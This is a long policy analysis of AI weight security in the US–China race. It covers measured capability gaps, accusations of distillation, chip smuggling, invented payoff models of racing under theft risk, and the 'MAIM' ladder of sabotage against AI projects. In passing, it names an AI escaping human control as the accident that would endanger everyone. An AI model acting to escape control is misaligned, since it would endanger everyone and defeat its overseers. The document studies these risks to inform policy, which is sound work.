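Even if a leader protected its weights completely, a rival could still distil its models, smuggle or rent chips, hire people who know its methods, read published research and make discoveries of its own. Secure weights preserve a lead only if all these other routes are slow. China's record so far is the best guide to how slow they are, because nobody has publicly documented a Chinese company working from stolen American weights.

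### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

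These figures depend heavily on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Gaps in test scores also swing widely. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, put the best closed model 12 points ahead of the best open one before K3.1 Pro. On launch day the gap was 3 points (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later it was 11 or 12 again, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). A claim that China has caught up, or that it is falling behind, may therefore reflect only which company released a model last.

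In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162), while the newest closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it was for most of 2025.

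Open models are also further behind on tests that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 sets of tests, put them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can train on questions like the public ones, deliberately or by accident, and get a score that overstates its model's ability. This may be why NIST, the American standards agency, got one of the longer estimates of the gap when it included two sets of unpublished questions.

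| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, on nine sets of tests in five fields | About 8 months |

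The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited an analysis by Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. But five months is only slightly less than six, and American companies had released stronger models in the meantime.

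Other Chinese models are much weaker at hacking. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot then deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. A low score may therefore reflect what a company chose to release rather than the best its engineers can build.

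### The models nobody outside can test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader finishes a model four months before releasing it, a rival that matches it three months after the release is seven months behind.

A model with restricted access can be far ahead. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. Chinese companies may also hold models back. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary. The real gap between the two countries could therefore be smaller than the public one, but America's far greater compute means it is more likely to be larger.

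A private model is a better target for a thief than a public one. In the example above, stealing the private model would save the rival seven months, compared with three for the public model. The rival also can't use distillation as an alternative to stealing a private model.

But keeping one model private does little if another company sells a similar one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and Mantell and Stewart put the two only three points apart in cybersecurity. American agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then came within two points of GPT-5.5. Nobody has shown that it got that close because of the distilled data, but Z.ai evidently didn't need Mythos Preview to do it.

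### How much of China's progress depends on distillation?

In their joint warning of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies got round bans on Chinese customers by buying access through grey-market middlemen, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

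The agencies are well placed to know that the campaigns happened and were large, but they offer much less evidence of what the campaigns achieved. They say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" without estimating how many months it saves. Some of their dates also conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September of that year, so DeepSeek could have used data from them only in later versions.

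Kimi K3 is the most important case, because the agencies say that Moonshot trained it with a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to Raschka, Fable 5 was setting records from about 9 June 2026. Moonshot was already promoting K3 at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, less than six weeks later. Moonshot probably had enough time to use Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, which refines an already capable model, but hardly enough to build a model as large as K3 from them. Fable 5 may have made K3 considerably better, but Moonshot must already have had a strong model to improve.

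The House committee's finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation adds less to the existing accusations than it seems to. The investigators got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which know more about using Chinese models than about how Chinese companies train them. Their evidence on training could come from the September warning, conversations with American AI developers and classified briefings. The warning and the conversations are not independent of the existing accusations, and the public can't check the classified briefings.

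Anthropic has better evidence from inside China. It cites an article in a state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use it to avoid building their own sources of training data. Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic also attributes the labs' progress to smuggled chips, rented data centres and excellent researchers, and doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It is also a victim of distillation and competes with the companies it accuses.

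Ryan Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud involved in distillation, but he thinks officials overrate distillation's effect. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he argues that R1's gain in efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that Moonshot developed its own method for making many AI agents work together. On this view, ending distillation would slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

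The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations of AI theft "pure slander", according to Lawfare. Moonshot was more specific. It said that K3's improvement came from its own design, and listed several technical innovations that a company could not have obtained by copying another model's answers. This is a fair point about the design, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train it partly on Claude's answers.

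Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was a rough test of whether Chinese companies depend on distillation, because it came out after Anthropic strengthened its defences against the practice. It was closer to the leaders at launch than K3 had been, and 佘 calls it a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Before its release, Chinese companies had gone about two months without a major new model, which many people took as proof that they had depended on distillation.

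It is one, but few of the accusers go that far. Moonshot could have kept answers it had collected earlier, or distilled other companies' models, and outsiders don't know how well Anthropic's defences worked. Still, Maier reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement largely to using much more compute for reinforcement learning, which a company can keep doing after it loses access to American models. Fedasiuk's view fits this evidence best. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies time, but nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much.

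### Chips, people and ideas

Chinese companies have also got round the chip restrictions. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the law allowed because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

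An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when data centres use advanced chips to supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppose that losing this computing power made a Chinese company release a major model once a year instead of every six months, and that each new model still came out three months behind the leaders. Just before its next release, the company would then be about 15 months behind instead of nine. The rule is too new for the gaps measured so far to show whether this will happen.

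The gap is surprisingly short given how little compute China has. About 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet the lags that Raschka measured at the launch of the main Chinese models fell from 130 days to 95 and then to 64. If progress depended only on compute, the lag should have grown with every generation. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign of a growing lead.

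America's sevenfold advantage in compute overstates the gap between individual companies, since many American labs share that compute and use much of it to serve customers. Even so, a rival that stays a steady distance behind must be improving as fast as the leader, so following must take much less compute than leading. A follower knows which approaches have worked and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. The formula for the lead after a theft left this out, so it probably exaggerates how far ahead extra chips would keep a leader whose rival can learn from its work.

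Even if the leader kept its weights safe on an isolated server, followers could still learn through ordinary use of its products. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for its own software development. That could help its engineers work faster even if they never trained a model on Claude's answers. Companies can also read their competitors' papers, and engineers who change jobs can take unpublished methods with them.

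Closed labs could still widen their lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they may be able to keep training their models directly on user feedback. A rival that copied such a model's answers, or a thief who stole its weights, would lack the feedback that kept improving the model.

### What would safe weights protect?

If a rival is three months behind without stealing any weights, stealing the leader's best public model gains it at most about three months, and less if it needs time to get the model running on its own chips. Levin's example of a theft assumed that the rival would otherwise need 18 months to match the stolen model, so that theft would do far more damage than stealing a public model in December 2026 would have done.

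For the same reason, strong security for a public model protects a lead of only about three months. A leader that needs four months for safety work can't finish in time even if nobody steals anything, let alone take the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner thinks may be necessary. To get the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, American companies and their government would also have to block most of the other ways rivals catch up.

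This weakens a simple version of each side's argument. Critics of racing can't say that theft would destroy a long lead over China, because, judging by public models, there is no such lead. They can say that the leader gains little for the risks of racing, but that would be just as true if its weights were perfectly safe. People who want to race while protecting the weights can't expect that protection alone to produce a comfortable lead.

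Weight security becomes much more valuable when the leader keeps its best model private, especially if that model can do AI research. Keeping it private stops rivals from distilling or using the model, but stealing the weights would let them do both. The three-month gap between public models is a poor guide to the lead in that case. A rival that has kept pace by learning from American products might fall behind quickly once the best ones are no longer for sale, or it might turn out to have needed them less than Washington believed.

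### Does the best model matter most?

Some people think that both sides pay too much attention to the best model. They think a country gains most from AI by using it widely, in factories, offices, hospitals and armed forces, and that a model a few months out of date is good enough for most of that work. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America has bet on having the most advanced models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

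Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It calls the intelligence of the models the most important part of the competition, partly because better models attract more users. But it says China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster across its economy and security services and by selling them cheaply abroad. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, China gains the advantage even though its models are still a few months behind.

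The House Homeland Security Committee thinks China is deliberately pursuing foreign customers. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making it hard for customers to leave. The committee also found that some Chinese developers had begun using new licences that require certain large users to negotiate separate agreements.

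It is hard to tell how far this has gone. Fedasiuk wrote in August that Chinese open models handled most of the world's AI workloads, but Anthropic had written in May that businesses adopted them less than closed American ones. Chinese models are not always much cheaper. Willison found that K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

"Adoption" can also mean either how widely a country uses AI or how widely its models are used, and people who make the argument from adoption don't always say which they mean. An American manufacturer that runs its factory with a Chinese model adds to China's share of the AI market, but the gain in productivity goes to America. The factory may matter more than the model's origin if widespread use makes a country strong, but the origin matters more if the danger is dependence.

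If either version is right, stealing weights accomplishes less than both sides suppose. A stolen model would give Chinese factories a few months' improvement in software, but companies may still need years to buy machines, retrain staff and reorganise their work around AI. Companies in the leading country would have to make the same changes, even if its models were never stolen.

The argument is much less convincing for abilities that a small group can use immediately. A military hacking unit with the best model doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt it. The same goes for a lab that uses its model to build a better one, and a large enough advantage in building models could outweigh years of wider adoption elsewhere. How much a country should worry about theft of its weights therefore depends on whether it expects AI to change the balance of power gradually, through wide adoption, or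 suddenly, through a few users.

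## How does theft risk change the incentive to race?

A country that expects a rival to steal its best model might decide that racing is pointless. Or it might race harder, because sharing a powerful system with a rival is better than watching the rival build one alone. Either response can be rational, depending on how likely theft is, whether the country could steal from its rival in turn, and whether the rival could build the same system without stealing.

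### The same odds of theft, three different answers

A small model illustrates this. None of the writers discussed here proposed it, and its values are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

Suppose that being the only country with a decisive AI system is worth 100, sharing the system with a rival is worth 40, and the rival having it alone is worth 0. Racing raises a country's chance of finishing first by 0.3, for example from 50% to 80%. But haste causes accidents, which lower the country's payoff by 10 on average, so racing is worthwhile only if the better chance of finishing first adds more than 10. Let q be the chance that a country able to steal the winner's system succeeds.

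If both sides can steal, finishing first is worth 100 − 60q on average, because a theft cuts the prize from 100 to 40. Finishing second is worth 40q, because the loser may be able to steal the system. Racing makes the better result more likely by 0.3:

gain = 0.3 × [(100 − 60q) − 40q] = 30(1 − q)

This is more than 10 only if q is below two-thirds.

If only the rival can steal, a country that finishes second gets nothing. The gain from racing is then 0.3(100 − 60q), which is 12 even when theft is certain (q = 1), so the country is still better off racing.

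Now suppose that the rival can't build the system on its own, while the leader is sure to succeed if it tries. If the leader holds back, nobody has the technology, an outcome the leader values at 60. If the leader goes ahead, its expected payoff is 100 − 60q, minus the 10 for accidents. This is more than 60 only if q is below one-half.

| Situation | Net gain with no theft | With an even chance of theft | With certain theft | Racing pays if |
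|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can steal | 20 | 5 | −10 | q is below 2/3 |
| Only the rival can steal | 20 | 11 | 2 | always |
| The rival can't get there unaided | 30 | 0 | −30 | q is below 1/2 |

The answer varies from case to case because theft changes the value of losing as well as the value of winning. When both sides can steal, theft hurts the winner and helps the loser. If theft is certain, both end up with 40 whoever finishes first, so neither gains by racing. When only the rival can steal, theft makes winning less valuable but doesn't help a country that loses, so the leader still wants to win. When the rival depends on the leader's work, the leader can hold back without losing, and racing would give the rival something it could never have had otherwise.

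This explains much of the disagreement between Harjas and Aschenbrenner. Harjas's advice to wait makes sense if China needs American models to keep up, while Aschenbrenner fears an American defeat that spying could not reverse.

The relationship between the United States and China probably lies somewhere between these situations. China has strong researchers, so an American pause wouldn't leave the world without the technology. But American intelligence agencies can steal too. If the rival has a chance *a* of stealing from the leader, and the leader has a chance *b* of stealing from the rival, the gain from racing becomes 0.3(100 − 60a − 40b). When the rival is certain to succeed, racing is worthwhile only if the leader's own chance is below one in six, so anyone who wants to race despite near-certain theft has to believe that American spies would very likely fail.

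However, a country that steals a decisive system a month after its rival finishes it may already be too late, in which case the theft is worth much less than 40. Countries can therefore rely less on theft when being first brings a larger advantage.

The case for racing against a rival that will certainly steal is also fragile. The net gain is only 2, so racing would no longer be worthwhile if the harm from accidents were 13 instead of 10. The same is true if shared possession is valued at 30, which is reasonable for anyone who thinks that two governments with the same system would both rush through the most dangerous stage. People who oppose racing altogether are in effect claiming that the harm from accidents exceeds 30, in which case racing against a capable rival isn't worthwhile even with perfect security.

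The calculations so far also treat the chance of theft as fixed, but a company in a hurry may neglect security. Suppose only the rival can steal, the leader has an even chance of winning without racing, and haste doubles the chance of theft from 40% to 80%. Not racing is then worth 38 and racing only 31.6. A guarded race, which keeps the chance of theft at 40%, is worth 50.8. Even if strict security slowed the leader, so that racing added 0.2 to its chance of winning instead of 0.3, a guarded race would be worth 43.2, still more than not racing. With these numbers, an unguarded race is worse than no race, which supports one part of the argument that Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers make.

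### Does better security make the race faster?

In the model, better security also has the drawback of giving both countries a stronger reason to race. A country that protects its AI from theft has more to gain by winning, because it can keep what it builds. Its rival has more to lose by coming second, because it can no longer copy the winner.

Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of stealing from the leader, and the leader has a 60% chance of stealing from the rival. Racing would gain the leader 8.4 and the rival 9.6. Both gains are smaller than the harm from accidents, which is 10, so neither races. The leader then improves its security and cuts the rival's chance of theft to 20%. Racing would now gain the leader 19.2 and the rival 16.8, so both race.

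Whether security makes the leader worse off depends on whose accidents hurt it. If the two countries start level and both race, their efforts cancel out and each still has an even chance of winning. Securing its model raises the leader's expected result from 38 to 46 if it suffers only from its own accidents, but lowers it to 36 if each country's accidents hurt both. The lower figure is more relevant to the accidents people worry about most, because an AI that escaped human control would endanger everyone. In that case, security leaves the leader slightly worse off and its rival much worse off.

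*Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and AGI would arrive only if a rich group paid for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies between these extremes, and each improvement in security moves it closer to the one where theft is impossible.

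The post then raises a problem with its own argument. States can almost certainly steal from the leading companies, so investors should expect governments to take any AGI these companies build. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI. The post calls it equally puzzling that anyone pays to develop models and then gives them away.

The most likely explanation is that a company can still make money from a model that others have copied. An intelligence agency that steals a model won't use it to run a competing chatbot service. Suppose being first to market is worth an extra 40 to the winner, and theft can't reduce this. When both sides can steal and theft is certain, racing then brings in 12 instead of nothing, which is enough to make it worthwhile again.

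The argument that security speeds up the race applies better to governments than to companies. A government that wants military superiority loses much of the advantage it hoped for if a rival copies its model, while a company that wants subscribers loses much less. Companies have set the pace so far, so better security would probably speed up the race only a little. Security could matter more if a government started funding the work, or if companies kept their best models for research instead of selling access to them.

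*Hot Take* also leaves out misuse, and concedes that anyone worried mainly about misuse has a much stronger reason to want security. Each theft gives another group a model it might use for an attack, whatever the effect on the race.

### Can the ability to steal reassure a rival?

Oliver Habryka offers a different reason to doubt that stronger security would calm a race. Trevor Levin (tlevin) had argued in a LessWrong thread that models able to speed up AI research dramatically need strong security, because a theft could leave several countries or companies under pressure to rush. Habryka replied that the race might get worse if a country feared that its rival had a decisive model and couldn't steal the model to find out. He guessed that it would be best if the major nations could all get access to each other's models. He also thought that sprinting for a lead is less tempting when opponents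 can catch up almost immediately, though he considered this less important than the reassurance that access would provide. He was not very confident, and said he didn't know whether protecting models would make the race better or worse.

An example from the thread shows how uncertainty could drive a race between two countries that would both rather slow down. The countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. Since falling behind would be terrible, each invests more. Each then notices the other's investment and responds by investing more again. If they could check that they were level, neither would need to start racing. Nuclear powers have a similar reason to want to know how many warheads the other side has.

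AI differs from warheads in two ways that weaken the comparison. A country can count a rival's warheads without acquiring any, but if it steals a model to inspect it, it also acquires the model. And a country that already has several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from another thousand, whereas a country that stole a powerful model and didn't use it to build a better one might lose to an opponent that did.

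The leader also bears most of the burden of providing this reassurance. As another participant in the thread objected, a government would hardly let foreigners take its most valuable technology so they could estimate its progress more accurately. The reassurance wouldn't last either, because a thief who steals a model in March can't tell from it what the leader has in June. And if the thief keeps the theft secret, the leader learns nothing about the thief.

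Somebody in the thread suggested that a country could reassure its rivals without theft by letting them use its best model over the internet while keeping the weights safe. But the owner could connect them to a weaker model or deliberately limit the best one, and they would have no easy way to tell. *AI 2040*, a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others that Lawfare discussed with him, has the United States and China open their AI research to each other to provide the same reassurance.

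Spying might also make a race more dangerous if it gives firms only slightly better information about their rivals. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a formal model of a race in which firms can stop before a disaster and can detect, after a delay, whether a rival has stopped. If the firms trust each other too little, they always race until the disaster happens. With more trust, they may stop at once or race until the disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster detection can then make firms less willing to stop, because each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first, and faster detection makes waiting less risky. Stopping becomes the safe choice again only when detection is fast enough.

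This matters for Habryka's argument because theft is a slow and unreliable way to watch a rival. Theft occasionally shows a country what its rival has built, but not whether the rival has stopped. A government that relied on its spies might therefore wait for confirmation that came too late. The model concerns firms that would all prefer to avoid disaster, so it applies less to a government that cares mainly about winning.

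There is little direct evidence of how leaders would behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the role-playing games it describes. This suggests that people playing governments think of theft quickly, but it doesn't show whether a successful theft makes them calmer.

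In the most convincing reply to Habryka in the LessWrong thread, the author expects labs to become secure eventually and thinks the important question is when. In the author's example, a company builds a model for commercial reasons despite the risk of theft. The model speeds up AI research tenfold, but the company's security is weak and China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft. But China's research has also sped up, and America races towards far more capable systems to stay ahead.

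Securing the company late is worse here than securing it early because the leader has already lost much of its advantage. It also removes the reassurance Habryka values, since China can no longer see what the Americans build next. If the company had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger negotiating position. In Levin's example, the leader loses 12 months of safe planning time if a theft happens at this stage.

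A company with poor security might pause to improve it, which would at least slow the race for a while. According to the reply, this is doubtful if AI is advancing quickly, and the pause could come at the wrong time anyway. A pause is most useful once the developer has a very capable model to study and to help with safety work, and a pause for security might come before then.

Greenblatt forecasts that security will be weak at first and much better later, which makes this sequence look likely. If he is right, rivals will be able to see each other's work early on but will lose that ability when it matters most. Habryka expects security to stay weak, especially for a model that is connected to the internet or that thousands of people need access to. In that case, rivals would continue to see each other's work even then.

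### Would a faster race be a safer one?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that if uncertainty about a rival is dangerous, it might be better to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, during a long period in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. When a state can't tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence, it tends to assume the worst. It arms itself, its neighbours do the same, and one of them may decide to strike before it falls behind. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other.

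AI makes this problem worse because progress is hard to observe. Governments can count missile silos in satellite images, but much of the progress in AI is in private code and data. Companies also do most of the work, and their plans may differ from those of their governments.

Kreps therefore argues that faster development could make the world more stable, provided that governments could follow each other's progress. Publishing test results and information about computing power and energy use might be enough, without releasing the models. She also expects AGI to help, because leaders could use it to predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. The two sides would be less likely to misunderstand each other if their systems made similar forecasts.

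This argument depends mostly on the condition about transparency. A fast race in secret would shorten the uncertain period but make each month of it more frightening, since a rival could leap ahead between one intelligence report and the next. Kreps accepts that opening up while a rival stays secret could put a country at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. She answers that countries could open up in small steps that each side can check. Those steps would be valuable at any speed, so her argument supports transparency more than it supports racing.

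Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave plenty of time for dangerous misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If his forecast is closer, the uncertain period is already short, and shortening it further would gain little. It would also leave less time to test each system, which is Brundage's main objection to racing.

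Strong security is hard to reconcile with Kreps's recommendations, because the measures that stop a rival from copying a model can also hide how advanced the model is. A country that raced and locked down its labs would move as fast as she recommends, but without the openness that is supposed to make racing safe.

### What can a rival do if it cannot steal?

A rival that can neither copy a decisive system nor build its own in time may try to stop the leader from finishing. Katzke and Futerman present this as half of the dilemma facing a country that races. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known account of it, written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this dynamic Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual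 assured destruction.

They reason that a bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the country making it keeps control of its AI. Other states will therefore sabotage any project that seems about to succeed, and a government that expects this should see no point in trying. They think this could create a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a lengthy treaty negotiation.

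Their example of how a state might step up its attacks includes the theft of weights:

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reads a developer's workplace messages and watches its buildings and employees' devices |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, secretly spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often |
| Open sabotage | Deletes code, or launches cyberattacks on data centres or power plants |
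| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a leader can't protect itself against all of this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the leader values.

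They also advise against trying to make AI labs secure against superpowers. They want labs to be able to stop terrorists, whom they consider far more likely than states to make biological weapons, and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons, because nobody can undo a public release. But stopping a superpower could take years, and it would drive away many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on and increase the risk of sabotage. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks said that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let China see almost everything American AI companies were doing. He didn't urge the companies to do much about it, and he compared this openness with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft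 fly over their territory to reduce suspicion.

The invented values from the earlier model show how security could provoke sabotage. Take a rival that can't build the system itself, and suppose that it also values a world without the technology at 60. Sabotage works half the time, and retaliation costs the rival 15 on average. If the rival does nothing, it can expect 40q from a possible theft. Sabotage changes its result by:

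0.5 × (60 − 40q) − 15 = 15 − 20q

The rival therefore gains from sabotage if its chance of stealing the system is below 75%. At 80%, it does better to wait. If the leader cuts the chance to 20%, the rival gains 11 from sabotage.

But a lab that becomes harder to steal from usually becomes harder to sabotage as well. An intruder who can copy the weights can often damage them, and an employee whom a foreign government is blackmailing could do either. If the same security measures reduced the chance of successful sabotage from one-half to one-fifth, the rival would lose 4.6 by trying. Security is most likely to provoke sabotage when it protects the weights but leaves the training runs and power supply exposed. If a lab protects all of them, its rival would have to resort to missiles, which are much riskier to use against a nuclear power than a computer virus.

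Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests a deeper problem with MAIM. He studies how a country might discourage attacks on its AI projects, and points out that many could remain secret. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't credibly threaten to retaliate, so covert sabotage is hard to deter. But secrecy also makes sabotage a poor threat, even though it seems to help Hendrycks's argument by making sabotage easier. A government gives up a project only if it believes that others will wreck it, and Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge.

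The attacks they recommend work in the opposite way. They note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. Engineers whose run failed would probably blame a bug, fix what they could and start again. Covert attacks may delay a project, but they give the government behind it no reason to abandon it. An open attack makes the reason clear, but may start the conflict that secrecy was supposed to avoid. Deterrence could still work if states announced in advance that they would sabotage certain projects, but each would have to guess when an ordinary research project had become one of them.

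If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a rival has much less to fear than MAIM assumes. Mueller answers that beliefs matter more than the facts, since a government might attack if it wrongly thought its opponent was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Good spies could correct such a mistake, which is the best reason to worry about security so tight that a rival can see nothing. It is a weaker reason to let the rival have the weights, because an intelligence agency can often learn how far a project has got from its staff, electricity use and internal messages, without taking a working copy of the model.

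Leaving the weights exposed to theft by superpowers also makes MAIM harder to maintain. A thief can use a stolen model that does AI research to start its own bid for superintelligence, and there are then two projects to deter. The model could also leak to terrorists from each new holder, which is the outcome Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to prevent.

Finally, a rival could combine theft with sabotage. The former NSA officers who spoke to Harris and Harris expected China to copy the work and then quietly disrupt the American project. If the disruption succeeded, the leader would get roughly 0, as it does when only its rival has the system, instead of the 40 it gets when both have it. The country in the earlier example had reason to race even when theft was certain, because only its rival could steal. If every theft led to successful sabotage, that country's gain from racing would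 fall from 0.3(100 − 60q) to 30(1 − q), and racing would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft was below two-thirds. Real sabotage would probably do less damage, because the leader would still have its own copy of the model. But a country that wants to race despite theft has to be able to keep working after a breach.

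## What can a leader do besides racing or standing still?

A leader that worries about theft has options besides stopping work and racing at full speed. It can wait to build each model until it can protect it, slow down while keeping its lead, negotiate limits with its rival, publish its weights, or prepare for several futures. Some people who propose these options worry more about losing control of AI than about theft, but how well each option works depends on how well the leader can protect its models.

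### Build only what you can guard

A more gradual rule than Harjas's would let companies keep developing models as long as their security keeps up. Each company would decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous if stolen, and how much security each ability requires. It would then test its models during development and stop if one gained any of these abilities before the required security was in place.

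The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained a rule of this kind. A model reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helped each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and OpenAI had to have security controls of a matching standard. A model reached "Critical" if it could do AI research entirely by itself, or if it cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it had been in 2024. OpenAI had not yet worked out what security such a model would need, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

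This kind of rule doesn't require SL5 for an ordinary chatbot, which makes it cheaper than Harjas's. But it assumes that the company can improve its security about as fast as its models, and evidence from 2026 suggests that companies have not been doing so. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the weights are already on the company's servers, where an intruder could copy them the same day. So the company has to predict what its next model will be able to do and have the security in place before training finishes.

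Exceptions for rivals' behaviour are a further weakness. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. If every company used the same exception, each would only have to be slightly more protective than its least protective rival.

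In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone, and gave SL5 as an example.

This argument has some merit, because one company's security does little while its competitors are easy to steal from. Suppose two companies have equally good models and a state has an even chance of stealing each one. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 75% chance of getting at least one model. If the first company cuts its own risk to 10%, the state's chance falls only to 55%. If the second company then does the same, it falls to 19%. The first company's effort reduces the state's chance much more once the second has joined in, which is a good reason to bind both companies by law rather than exempt them both.

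An exception is easier to defend when the rival is China itself. If a Chinese lab has built an equally capable model, guarding the American one no longer keeps that capability from China. The company would still have reason to protect its model from criminals and other governments.

### Slow down, but stay ahead

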